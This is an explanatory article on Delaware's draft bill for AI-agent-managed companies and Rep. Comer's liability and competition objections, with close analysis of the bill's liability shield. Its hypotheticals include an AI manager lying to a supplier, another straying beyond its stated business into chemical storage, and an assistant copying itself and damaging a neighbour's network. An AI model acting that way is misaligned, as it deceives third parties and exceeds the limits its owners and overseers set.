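# James Comer's liability and competition objections to Delaware's proposed AI-run company

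## What Delaware has proposed

Officials in the US state of Delaware want to pass a law creating a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It would be managed by an AI agent, software that makes decisions and takes actions towards set goals without routine human supervision. A single owner, the "member", would put in the money and receive the profits. At first AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited test in which a regulator excuses approved firms from named rules and supervises them. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) sets out the plan. It is a 36-page draft bill dated June 2, which nobody has introduced yet. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, a critic of the plan and chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about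 it, as TechSpot reported in *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

### Limited liability, and why Delaware matters

A business's legal form determines who owes its debts. Someone who runs a business without forming a company owes them personally. Forming a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC) creates a separate legal entity that owns property, signs contracts and owes its own debts.

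Suppose a woman puts $20,000 into an LLC that delivers furniture, and the LLC ends up owing $100,000. Its creditors can take whatever the LLC still owns, but not her house. Unless a court finds special grounds to hold her liable for the LLC's debts, the most she can lose is her $20,000. This rule, called limited liability, is why many small businesses become companies. It does not excuse her own wrongs, so if she is driving the van when it hits somebody, she can owe damages herself.

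John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft bill's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, in June 2026 that the AIC is "like any limited liability company." He said people form one so that the owners are not automatically liable for its debts. The draft protects owners only under certain conditions, mainly that the AIC holds enough money.

A change to Delaware's company law has effects well beyond the state, because a business can form there and operate anywhere in the country. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* lists 2,287,728 registered entities at the end of 2025, roughly two for every resident. About 1.65 million were LLCs. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware, and founders formed 334,461 new entities there in 2025.

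Delaware depends unusually heavily on company taxes and filing fees, which brought in $2.05 billion in fiscal 2025. The *General Fund Revenue Worksheet* (2026) from DEFAC, the council that makes the state's official revenue forecasts, puts them at about $2.11 billion of $6.97 billion in General Fund revenue for fiscal 2026, or 30%. Press accounts often round this up to a third. Only personal income tax raises more, and the money is a large part of why Delaware can do without a general sales tax (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). Officials have reason to protect this revenue. Tesla, SpaceX and Dropbox have all moved their legal homes elsewhere, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn't released tax revenue data* (2026).

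At a June 2026 meeting covered by Spotlight Delaware, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, whose department registers companies, said a new entity form would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The test itself would bring in very little. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000 (§ 81-802 of the draft), so it would take some 20,000 of them to raise Delaware's company revenue by 1%. Substantial revenue would have to come from a permanent version, which Patibanda-Sanchez wants if the test goes well. She said the aim is "to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" and into the state's ordinary law.

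### From resolution to draft bill

The project began in June 2025 with House Joint Resolution 7, which directed Delaware's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for "agentic" AI. The resolution had sponsors from both parties, and Open States' *HJR 7* (2025) shows that it passed the House 40 to 0 on June 26 and the Senate 21 to 0 on June 30. Meyer signed it on July 23, but it did not itself create a sandbox. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), which announced the signing, noted that a sandbox "requires actual legislation to become reality" and gave January 2026 as the target for a draft.

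The AI Commission, set up in 2024, advises the state legislature, the General Assembly. It met two days after the signing and picked corporate governance as the first field to explore. Patibanda-Sanchez told the members that the "human touches" in current rules probably prevent an AI agent from starting an LLC, and asked whether the state should allow it. "We have way more questions than any kind of answer," she said, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*.

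Two groups then worked on the answer: a subcommittee of the Commission under Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur, and a group that Patibanda-Sanchez put together. According to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), dated December 22, the subcommittee planned to turn her group's ideas into draft legislation "in coming weeks". The draft is dated five months after the January target. Before then, in April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a type of digital currency. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project.

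The national announcement came on July 14, 2026, in a *Fortune* article. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that companies will use autonomous software whatever the law provides, and that giving it a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". John Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the state's private partners in the project.

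The text has not changed since then. On November 19 Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported that the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced, and linked to the June 2 version. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on Callahan's subcommittee, had said in June that the General Assembly would not take it up until 2027, which is the closest thing to a schedule so far. The draft's sponsor line is blank. Its heading names the 153rd General Assembly, which covers 2025 and 2026, so a bill in 2027 would go to a newly elected legislature. Because the bill imposes a tax, Delaware's constitution requires a three-fifths vote in each house, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.

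### How an AIC would work

Chapter 80 of the draft bill sets up the sandbox, and chapter 81 creates the AIC. Under § 81-101(b), chapter 81 is subject to the sandbox rules "in all respects", so the sandbox rules apply where the two differ.

An AIC would be formed much as an LLC is. Once the state has approved the test, the member files a certificate of formation (§ 81-201). The certificate must list the names of the company and its member, the address of its registered office, and the agent who accepts legal papers for it. It must also state that an AI agent runs the business and include a reasonably detailed statement of purpose describing what the business does. The member must contribute enough cash to meet the draft's requirement for adequate capital.

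An AIC may have only one member (§ 81-401) and may not own another AIC. The member designates an AI agent as manager. The agent then conducts the business and must document every action it takes in a signed record (§ 81-301). If the AIC loses its manager, the member has 30 days to designate a new AI agent and must run the company in the meantime. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member may change any of these, and must amend the agreement only if the change would make the summary wrong (§ 81-205).

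Quinn points to Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened as an experiment in April 2026, as an example of what such a manager might do. An AI agent named Luna chooses the shop's stock, sets prices and hires staff.

An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, for profit or not (§ 81-203). It could sue and be sued in its own name, and do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to its business within its statement of purpose (§ 81-204). "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," Zeberkiewicz said. When Spotlight Delaware asked him whether that included a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", adding that he did not believe a company would try it. The draft doesn't rule out such a plant by name, but the Sandbox Committee, the state body that admits applicants, could reject the plan.

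The legal entity in the draft is the company, and the AI agent holds a position in it, as a human manager does in an LLC. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* gets this slightly wrong, starting with the headline. One definition extends the word "person" to an AI agent, but only "when used with respect to the manager" (§ 81-102(22)), and no clause lets the agent own property or be sued in its own right. On a plain reading, the definition exists so that rules about managers still make sense when the manager is software.

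### How long the test would last

Participants could ask the Sandbox Committee to exempt them from particular Delaware statutes, regulations or licences. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply to them (§ 8003(d)). No one yet knows which exemptions firms would want. "We'll find out when people apply," Callahan said.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the program ends in 30 months. That is correct for the sandbox, but the draft has four separate periods:

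| Period | Length | Runs from | Source in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | Enactment | Section 4 |
| The sandbox | 30 months | End of preparation | § 8003(b) |
| A single test | Up to 24 months | Issue of the AIC's registration number | § 8007(a)(2) |
| The whole Act | 36 months | Enactment | Section 5 |

If preparation takes the full six months, the sandbox and the Act end at the same time. A firm that wants the full 24 months of testing would have to register within the sandbox's first six months, because the sandbox would close before a later test could finish.

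The periods fit badly with the sandbox's purpose, which is to inform legislators. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise the General Assembly "a full record for deciding how to legislate", but under § 8013 the Sandbox Committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test ends. If that test runs until the sandbox closes, the deadline for the report falls at least 36 months after enactment, on or after the day the Act expires. Legislators who wanted to keep AICs going without a gap might have to vote before they had read the report. Interim reports would solve the problem, but the draft only allows the committee to publish them and does not require it to. This problem is inferred from the dates in the text, and a one-line amendment could fix it.

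It is also unclear what happens to an AIC that is still in business when the Act expires. Section 81-203(c) gives AICs "perpetual duration", subject to other Delaware law, and the draft has no transition clause. A participant with continuing duties must fulfil them or find someone else who will (§ 8009(c)).

### Who may take part

Several accounts describe the owner of an AIC as a human. The headline of Cawley's (2026) *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* ends "with only a single human needed". But PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* refers to a "human or organizational member", and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez themselves wrote "a person or an entity".

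Under the draft, an individual cannot apply. An applicant must be an entity organized under Delaware law (§ 8005(b)), and the definition of "entity" expressly excludes individuals (§ 8001(8)c). The confusion is understandable because chapter 81 lists "an individual" among those who can be a member (§ 81-102(16)) and provides for the member's death. But the sandbox rules override chapter 81. The most likely explanation is that the drafters wrote chapter 81 to remain in force after the test, when individuals could become members. For now, the two chapters together allow only Delaware corporations, limited partnerships, statutory trusts and LLCs to apply. The headline is also wrong about who sets up the company, since the member forms it and the AI agent only runs it.

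In practice this keeps out very few people. Anyone can form a Delaware LLC, often within a day, and have the LLC apply. A firm from Texas or Germany can do the same with a subsidiary. One person could therefore be behind an AIC through an LLC, with two layers of limited liability separating that person from the AIC's debts. The Sandbox Committee may also make agreements with regulators elsewhere under which it recognizes firms from their jurisdictions as participants (§ 8012(c)).

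The limit on customers is stricter, though press coverage has mostly omitted it. A participant may test its innovation "only ... with a counterparty" (§ 8007(b)), meaning an entity that enters into transactions with the AIC (§ 8001(6)). "Entity" again excludes individuals, so as written, the test allows only businesses, charities and government agencies as customers. An AIC could write software for a hospital or buy freight for a manufacturer, but it could not run a shop that sells to the public, like Andon Market, or deal with a self-employed plumber who has never formed a company.

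Callahan has argued for the sandbox by citing the trouble that unaccountable AI agents cause for "ordinary Delawareans" who deal with them, but the test he helped design mostly excludes such dealings. The draft does not settle whether an AIC could hire staff, since an employee is an individual but a job contract may not count as testing the innovation. The limit also does not fully protect the public from harm. Applicants must describe the risks to "a person that is not a counterparty" (§ 8005(c)(4)), so the drafters evidently expected that an AIC could hurt people who never did business with it.

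## What Comer's letter says and demands

On October 26, Comer, a Kentucky Republican, wrote to Governor Meyer, a Democrat, and gave him until November 9 to answer. Comer's committee announced an investigation the same day in a release headed "Comer Investigates Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency in Delaware Initiative", according to Targeted News Service, a Washington wire service.

### The allegations

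Comer's main complaint is that an AIC could let its owner escape liability when the AI agent does something reckless or harmful. He argues that powerful AI firms and their investors would be among those protected. He also alleges anticompetitive regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, and says Delaware could protect wealthy AI investors while locking out their competitors. He adds that the initiative lacks transparency.

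Comer's complaints about liability and competition are predictions, because no AIC exists that could have hurt anyone or crowded out a rival. Much of the evidence on whether he is right has to come from the wording of the draft, which anyone can read. Outsiders can't easily see how Delaware arrived at that wording, so Comer needs the state's records to find out.

Comer has some independent support on liability. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the proposed shield seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification. Baker's criticism is narrower than Comer's, because careless drafting could make a shield too generous even if no one meant it to help powerful firms.

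Months before the letter, Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the sandbox would be the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. That remark also helps Comer, because it means the shield is central to the plan and that removing it would probably leave Delaware with few applicants. It doesn't prove that the shield is unusually strong, since any business can already get limited liability by forming an LLC. The attraction may simply be having limited liability for a company that an AI agent lawfully runs.

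The charge about transparency could mean that Delaware made the plan behind closed doors. This is only partly fair, since the legislature voted on the sandbox resolution in public, reporters covered the June meeting and the draft has been online for months. But the state's dealings with its private partners are harder to follow.

Comer may instead mean that the AICs themselves would be hard to scrutinize. The draft gives this objection more support because, as Quinn reported, it would exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act many of the records that companies submit to regulators. That secrecy would make both of his other complaints harder to check. An injured person might struggle to find out what regulators knew about an AI agent, and a rejected applicant might never learn why a rival was accepted. But the proposed exemption isn't law, so it gives Delaware no reason to withhold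 anything from Comer now.

### The records he wants

Comer asked for documents on two subjects, TechSpot reported: safety assessments and industry involvement. They bear on his objections in different ways.

Safety assessments could cover how AI agents behave when they run a business. If Delaware had tested several agents and found that they often broke contracts or ignored safety rules, that would suggest that harm was more likely and make the question of who pays for it more pressing. Good results would weaken Comer's case but not defeat it, since an agent that rarely causes harm can still cause a very expensive accident.

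An estimate of the possible losses would be more useful. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital amount, which an AIC must hold both above its liabilities and in cash. If her office has compared possible amounts with the claims an AIC might face, the comparison would show how often injured people could expect full payment. If it has chosen an amount without making that comparison, Comer could fairly say that nobody knows whether the money would be enough.

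Delaware may have no safety assessments to hand over. Its defenders could reply that the sandbox is itself the assessment, and the state has described it that way from early on. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote in its 2025 report that the sandbox would "test and evaluate" agentic AI and its use in corporate governance. This reply is reasonable for questions that only experience can settle, such as how often an AI manager makes a costly mistake. It is weak on capital because members must put in the money when they form their companies, so the state has to choose the amount before it has any results.

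The records on industry involvement matter mainly to the competition objection. Norm Ai's involvement is not in doubt, since its website introduces a copy of the *Fortune* article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez as "announcing Norm Ai's partnership with the state of Delaware". The Next Web went further and called it "the catch" that the official who would run the plan had written it with "the founder of the firm building it". This conflates the article, which Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay wrote, with the bill, which was principally written by Zeberkiewicz. The records could show how much of the bill, if any, came from Norm Ai.

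The most informative records would be successive drafts and companies' comments on them. Signs of capture would be that a company asks for a clause, the clause appears in the next draft, and it helps that company more than its rivals. A clear case would be a clause requiring every AIC to use a product that only one partner sells. The same records could also clear the state, for instance by showing that officials turned down requests from their partners or took advice from those partners' competitors.

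Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez point to a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent. Nay was therefore working on the idea two years before Delaware's legislature took up the sandbox. It would help to know whether he brought the idea to the state or officials went looking for someone who had already thought about it. Early emails would probably show which.

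These records are more important because Patibanda-Sanchez helped develop the proposal and would chair the Sandbox Committee, which decides who is admitted to the program. Neither role is improper in itself, but a company that had influence over her office during the drafting might still have some when applications arrive.

Even a complete set of records would leave much of the liability objection unresolved, because whether an owner must pay for what an AIC does depends on the bill's text and on how courts would read it.

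### Delaware's response

Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter, TechSpot reported on October 28. As of early December, nearly four weeks after the deadline, no fuller answer from Meyer, Patibanda-Sanchez or state legislators, including to Comer's questions about industry involvement, appears to be public. Delaware may have replied privately, and silence would not show that Comer is right. He has warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

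Supporters came closest to answering Comer in statements they made before his letter. Zeberkiewicz compared the AIC with an LLC, which implies that its liability shield is ordinary. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argued that an AIC gives injured people a defined target, which implies that it would make responsibility clearer. These statements address liability but not the charge that insiders wrote the rules for themselves.

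### The two objections as arguments

Comer's objections are easier to test when broken into steps. The liability objection runs as follows:

1. An AIC removes its owner's exposure to the cost of harm that the AI agent causes.
2. People whom the agent harms therefore go unpaid.
3. Owners can therefore profit from reckless AI.

Even if the owner isn't liable, people harmed by an AIC go unpaid only if its own money and insurance fall short. An invented example shows how such a shortfall can create an incentive to take risks for profit. A member puts $100,000 into an AIC that has no insurance. The AI agent can take a shortcut that earns an extra $40,000 but carries a 5% chance of an accident costing other people $2 million. In this example, the member withdraws the $40,000 before any accident happens and gets to keep it.

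| | Owner pays for all harm | Owner can lose only the $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Average cost of an accident to the owner | $100,000 (5% of $2 million) | $5,000 (5% of $100,000) |
| Average result for the owner | $60,000 loss | $35,000 gain |

The shield makes the shortcut worthwhile for the owner even though it does more harm than good overall. If the accident happens, the victims are left $1.9 million short. The owner would no longer benefit from the shortcut if the AIC had more than $800,000 in capital to lose, because 5% of that is $40,000. The owner would also not benefit if a court would make them pay, so the exceptions to the shield matter as much as the capital.

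The owner of an ordinary LLC could face the same figures, so to make a case against the AIC in particular, Comer needs to show that it would be worse than an LLC. His best argument is probably that an AIC leaves one fewer person to sue. If the woman with the furniture van hits someone, she can owe damages herself, but an AI manager has no money and nobody can sue it. This difference shrinks if the LLC already leaves its decisions to software.

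The competition objection also has three steps:

1. Insiders shape the rules for AICs.
2. The rules favour those insiders.
3. Rivals are shut out.

Norm Ai's partnership with the state is some evidence that insiders shaped the rules, but it does not by itself show that the rules favor those insiders or shut out rivals. Companies can help write rules that treat everyone alike, and a rule can give one firm an advantage without excluding the others. It also matters which rivals Comer means, because a rule could hurt one group without affecting the rest. He could mean other applicants to the sandbox, developers whose AI agents compete to manage AICs, or ordinary businesses that would have to compete with AICs from outside.

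Even without capture, a high capital requirement would favour rich applicants and could shut out their rivals. This puts Comer's two objections in some tension, because the obvious way to protect injured people is to make AICs hold more money. Requiring a little over $800,000 would remove the temptation in the example above, but it would also exclude every applicant who couldn't raise that much.

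## What the draft bill's liability shield covers

Comer's liability objection starts from the claim that an AIC removes its owner's exposure to the cost of harm. Whether it would do so depends mostly on § 81-303 of the draft. Clauses (a) and (b) give the member roughly the same protection that any LLC owner already has. Clause (c) extends that protection, but clause (d) makes the member personally liable in some situations where an LLC's owner would not be.

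### How the owner of an ordinary LLC can end up paying

Under § 18-303 of the Delaware LLC Act, an LLC's debts belong to the LLC alone, and nobody owes them "solely by reason of" being a member or manager. An owner can still be liable for other reasons. She may have guaranteed a loan, as banks often require of small firms, or caused the harm herself, for example by hitting someone while driving the company's van. Otherwise, a creditor who wants the owner's money has two main options, veil piercing and agency law.

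Veil piercing means that a court sets aside limited liability because the owner has abused it. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes and sits without a jury, does not do this lightly. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021) it listed the main things a judge looks at:

- whether the company had enough capital for what it was doing
- whether it was solvent
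- whether it observed formalities, such as keeping proper records
- whether the owner siphoned off its money
- whether it was just a facade for the owner

The creditor must also show fraud or a similar injustice. In that case the court let the claim go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that a corporate group had routed money around one of its companies so that the company couldn't pay a court judgment. An earlier Chancery decision, *Wallace v. Wood* (1999), was stricter and required the company to be a sham that existed only as a vehicle for fraud.

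The same test applies to LLCs. In *NetJets Aviation v. LHC Communications* (2008), a federal appeals court applying Delaware law allowed a claim against an LLC's sole owner to go to trial because there was evidence that he had moved money in and out of the company as he pleased. The court gave formalities less weight than it would for a corporation because the law requires few formalities from LLCs.

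The outcomes of veil-piercing claims are still hard to predict. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh write in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, that veil piercing "lacks coherence and consistency" and that nobody knows when or why a claim might arise.

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. It deals with an old problem, which Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* describes as hired people not always behaving as their employers expect. The person who assigns the job is the "principal" and the person who does it is the "agent", a legal term that long predates AI agents. If an LLC's driver hits a cyclist while delivering a sofa, the LLC has to pay, even if it chose and trained him carefully. If its purchasing agent signs a contract that the LLC authorized, the contract binds the LLC.

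A creditor who relies on agency law doesn't have to prove fraud or show that the company was short of money. But normally only the company is liable, because the LLC, not its owner, employs the driver. To hold the owner liable, the creditor must show that the LLC was acting as the owner's agent in the matter at issue, and ownership alone doesn't prove that. In *Phoenix Canada Oil v. Texaco* (1988), another federal appeals court applying Delaware law treated this as a separate claim from veil piercing and required a close link between the agency relationship and the harm. A parent company that sends a subsidiary to negotiate one deal for it might be liable only over that deal.

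How these rules apply to software is less settled. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that agency law could help determine who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but cautions against anthropomorphizing AI systems. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. On that view, nobody can escape liability by blaming the program. But if a company stands between the owner and the software, a court has to decide whether the owner or the company is the user.

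The draft answers part of this question. Under § 81-301(a), the AI agent is an agent of the AIC, so the AIC would be responsible for what the agent does in running the business. Section 81-303 covers when the member would be responsible for the AIC.

### The ordinary part of the shield

Clause (a) makes the AIC's debts its own and protects the member from owing them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". The wording closely follows the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that a number of other states, but not Delaware, have adopted. *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for company directors and officers, describes the AIC as giving owners the same kind of limited liability as a more traditional company, which is a fair description of clause (a).

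Clause (b) also resembles the uniform act but protects owners slightly less. Under the uniform act, neglecting formalities is not a ground for making an owner pay. The draft only rules it out as a ground "by itself", so a judge could still count missing records alongside other evidence of abuse.

This matters more for an AIC than for most LLCs because the draft requires both the member and the AI agent to document every action in a signed record (§ 81-404). If the AI agent stopped keeping its records and then ran up a large debt, the missing records might make it harder to find out what happened, but they would not in themselves make the member liable.

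Section 81-303 does not make the shield conditional on keeping an activity log or telling every counterparty that the AIC is a supervised test entity. If a member broke those rules, the Secretary of State could order the AIC to be dissolved (§ 8009(e)), but clause (a) protects the member even after dissolution. Some descriptions of the draft make the shield sound easier to lose than it is. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* lists the log, the disclosures and adequate capital as conditions for keeping it, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the shield exists "only for participants that follow the rules".

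### Where the draft goes further

Clause (c) blocks two ways of making the member pay for something the AIC did. It does so only if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time. To qualify, the AIC must have met a five-part test that includes holding a minimum amount of cash.

The first block prevents a court from holding the member liable solely because the AIC was the member's "instrumentality", a legal term for a company that its owner controls so completely that it makes no real decisions of its own. This makes little difference, because a creditor in Delaware would normally also have to show fraud or a similar injustice.

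The block on agency law matters more. A clothing company might form an AIC to buy fabric for it, and tell the AIC which mills to approach and what to offer. Suppose the AI agent lies to a mill about a rival buyer, and the rival loses a large order. If the company had used an LLC instead, the rival could argue that the LLC was acting as the company's agent and that the company should therefore pay, even if the LLC had plenty of money. Under clause (c), that argument would fail if the AIC was adequately capitalized.

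The date on which capital is tested also helps the owner. An AIC that had enough capital on the day its AI agent caused a disaster would probably satisfy clause (c), even if the resulting claims bankrupted it a month later.

The clause is imprecise in two ways. "Solely" clearly limits the block on the instrumentality argument, but may or may not limit the block on agency law. If it limits both, the rival in the example could still rely on agency law together with another ground. The clause could also apply to contracts. Agency law binds a principal to a contract its agent signs, so a literal reading might let the clothing company disown a fabric order it had told the AIC to sign in its name. A court would probably resist that result, and the drafters could rule it out by limiting the clause to claims for harm.

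If the AIC is not adequately capitalized, the member loses the extra protection of clause (c) but keeps that of clause (a). A creditor would still have to win a veil piercing or agency claim under ordinary law to hold the member liable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described the shield as covering the member "except where it fails to capitalize the company", which makes that liability sound automatic. The member would also have to make up the missing capital, and the AIC's creditors could enforce that duty (§ 81-403(c)).

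### When the member is liable anyway

Clause (d) makes the member liable, even when the AIC has enough capital, if the member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or caused or allowed business that the member knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose.

The fraud exception adds little to existing law. The exception for willful lawbreaking covers some carelessness as well as deliberate violations, because the draft defines a violation as willful if the person committing it "knew or should have known" that the law prohibited conduct of that kind (§ 81-102(29)). But the member must have "used" the AIC for the violation, which is harder to prove when the AI agent came up with it.

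LLC law has no real equivalent to the exception for business outside the statement of purpose. An LLC that delivers furniture can start repairing roofs, and the change alone doesn't make its owner liable. But suppose an AIC's stated purpose is to book freight for manufacturers, and its AI agent starts storing chemicals for the same customers to make more money. The member notices the new income in the accounts and lets the storage continue, and a tank leaks. The member would be personally liable, even though the storage business was legal, honest and adequately capitalized.

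This exception may be the one owners have most reason to fear. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez left it out of their summary of the shield, but TechSpot included it. An owner could reduce the risk by writing a broad statement of purpose, although the draft requires a "reasonably detailed" description. The member may amend that description at any time (§ 81-202(a)). The member in the example could have added chemical storage as soon as the new income appeared, but the AIC would also have had to stay within the plan the Sandbox Committee approved.

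The draft doesn't specify how much a member liable under clause (d) would owe. The member could owe the cost of the harm from the forbidden activity or all of the AIC's debts. The narrower reading seems more likely, because clause (d) is an exception to clause (c), which is about particular acts.

The bill also doesn't make clear whether clause (d) lists every exception. Section 81-105 keeps general principles of law and equity in force where they don't conflict with the chapter, so a court could probably still pierce the veil for an injustice short of fraud, such as an owner draining the AIC's money to avoid a claim.

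### Liability outside the shield

The bill protects an AIC's owners, called members, from the company's liabilities, but under § 81-302(c) they can still be held liable under other law for their own conduct. A member who chose an AI agent with known faults, or retrained it to skip safety checks, could face a negligence claim. The matching provision in the uniform act only preserves the company's liability for a member's conduct. Delaware's drafters added the member's own liability, so they do not seem to have wanted a complete shield.

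Section 8003(d) contains three more safeguards. A sandbox participant, which is also the AIC's member, is not immune from civil damages, remains subject to all Delaware criminal and consumer protection law, and remains subject to liability under chapter 81. The Sandbox Committee can excuse participants from many state rules, but it cannot waive these safeguards.

An injured person would probably fail if they argued that the words "not immune from civil damages" cancel the shield because the sandbox chapter overrides the AIC chapter. Those words mean that taking part in the sandbox is no defence, but the injured person still needs a valid claim against the member, and the same section refers back to chapter 81 for the member's liability. The guarantee on consumer law may also help fewer people than it appears to, since AICs could test their products only with businesses and other entities.

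Another provision could be read to shrink the shield considerably. Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose that the shield applies "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation" (§ 8008(a)(3)). Section 81-303 has no such limit. If an AIC's delivery robot hit a cyclist who had never done business with the AIC, the cyclist's lawyer could argue that the shield didn't apply because there was no transaction. A court would more likely treat § 81-303 as the rule and the disclosure as an inaccurate summary of it. But the drafters should settle the point, because it affects people who never chose to deal with an AIC.

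The draft also requires an AIC to reimburse members for what they have to pay because they are members, unless the claim arises from a breach of their duties of loyalty and care to the AIC or of the limits on taking money out of it (§ 81-704(a)). The LLC Act allows companies to promise such reimbursement but does not require it. Under the draft, a member who lost a lawsuit might seek repayment from the same money that the AIC's victims were trying to collect. A member who used the AIC for fraud would probably breach the duty of loyalty and lose the right to reimbursement, though this isn't explicit in the draft.

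### Comparison with an ordinary LLC

| Situation | Owner of a Delaware LLC | Member of an AIC | The AIC's member is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can't pay its debts | Not liable just for being the owner | Same | Equally protected |
| The owner personally causes harm | Liable | Liable | Equally protected |
| The company neglects formalities | One factor in veil piercing, with reduced weight | Not enough by itself | About equally protected |
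| The company acts as the owner's agent | Can be liable, however much money the company has | Not liable on that basis if the AIC is adequately capitalized | Better protected |
| The owner has to pay because of being the owner | The company may reimburse | The AIC must reimburse, with exceptions | Better protected |
| The owner uses the company to break the law | Liable for taking part personally, or if a court pierces the veil | Liable for fraud, or if the violation was "willful" in the draft's broad sense | Probably worse protected |
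| The company strays from its stated business | Not liable for that reason | Liable if the member caused or allowed it and should have known | Worse protected |
| The company needs more capital | No duty to add any without having agreed to | Must add it | Worse protected |

Comer's first step is therefore too strong if it means that the owner of an AIC would have nothing to fear. The draft leaves several ways to hold the owner liable, including some that don't exist for an LLC. A weaker version of his claim holds, because an owner who provides enough capital, behaves lawfully and keeps the AIC to its stated business would usually risk only the money in it, as most LLC owners do.

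The difference in agency law is the best evidence that the AIC's shield is more generous than an LLC's. Creditors rarely reach an LLC's owner through agency law, but they could have a stronger argument against the owner of an AI-run company. The member of an AIC chooses the AI agent and can alter it, and no other human need be in charge. A creditor could plausibly argue that the whole company is just the owner's software, which would be harder to argue about an LLC with an independent human manager.

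Supporters could defend clause (c) on this ground. Without it, courts might treat every AIC as its owner's tool, leaving the owner with less protection than someone who hires a human to run an LLC. The opposing view is that the claim against an AIC's owner is rightly stronger, because the owner is the only person in control. Clause (c) might give an AIC's owner the same protection as an LLC owner who hires a manager, but more than someone who runs an LLC with the same AI agent has today.

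### Is the extra protection justified?

Baker, the Berkeley law professor, criticized the shield as too generous and insufficiently justified. The second criticism is harder to answer than the first, which the comparison with an LLC partly supports. The draft is more generous on agency and reimbursement but stricter elsewhere.

Zeberkiewicz's defence that people form an AIC for the same reason as any LLC explains clause (a) but not clause (c). If the AIC only needed to match an LLC, the drafters could have copied § 18-303 and left agency law to the courts. They may have had good reasons for doing more, such as the risk that courts would treat the AI agent as the member's tool, but they haven't given any publicly.

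Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez offer a different argument, that AI-run business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, unless the United States gives it a legal home where it can be held accountable. Foreign competition is a real possibility, since Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for AI-run "Automated Companies" on May 29, 2026, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) notes. But this doesn't show that owners would leave if Delaware left out clause (c). Many might be satisfied with ordinary limited liability and clear permission to let an AI agent manage the company.

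The same post makes a scholarly case for companies "owned by humans, run by AIs", which it calls A-corps. The case starts from the difficulty of working out which AI caused a given harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of someone in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult or work alongside other developers' models. If one of them damaged a neighbour's network, the neighbour might not know whom to blame. A registered company would give the neighbour a named party to hold responsible, with its own assets to collect from.

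This is a good argument for having AICs, and it resembles Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's point about a "defined target" for damages. But it doesn't show that an AIC's owner should be safe from agency claims. Delaware could register AICs, require them to hold capital and still let injured people argue that an AIC had acted as its owner's agent. They could identify the owner from the certificate of formation.

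John Jenkins (2026) objects to the whole idea. In *Alternative Entities*, published on TheCorporateCounsel.net, a site for company lawyers, he asked why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. His joke is a weak test of the draft, because no owner could pay for a catastrophe on that scale, with or without a shield. Liability could still make an owner more careful beforehand, though, and that effect matters for the smaller accidents that an AIC is far more likely to cause.

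Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that capital requirements for each AI-run entity become ineffective because the entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner can divide a business among many of them and put little money in each, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). If an owner ran ten delivery robots through ten AICs, an accident involving one robot would put only that robot's AIC at risk.

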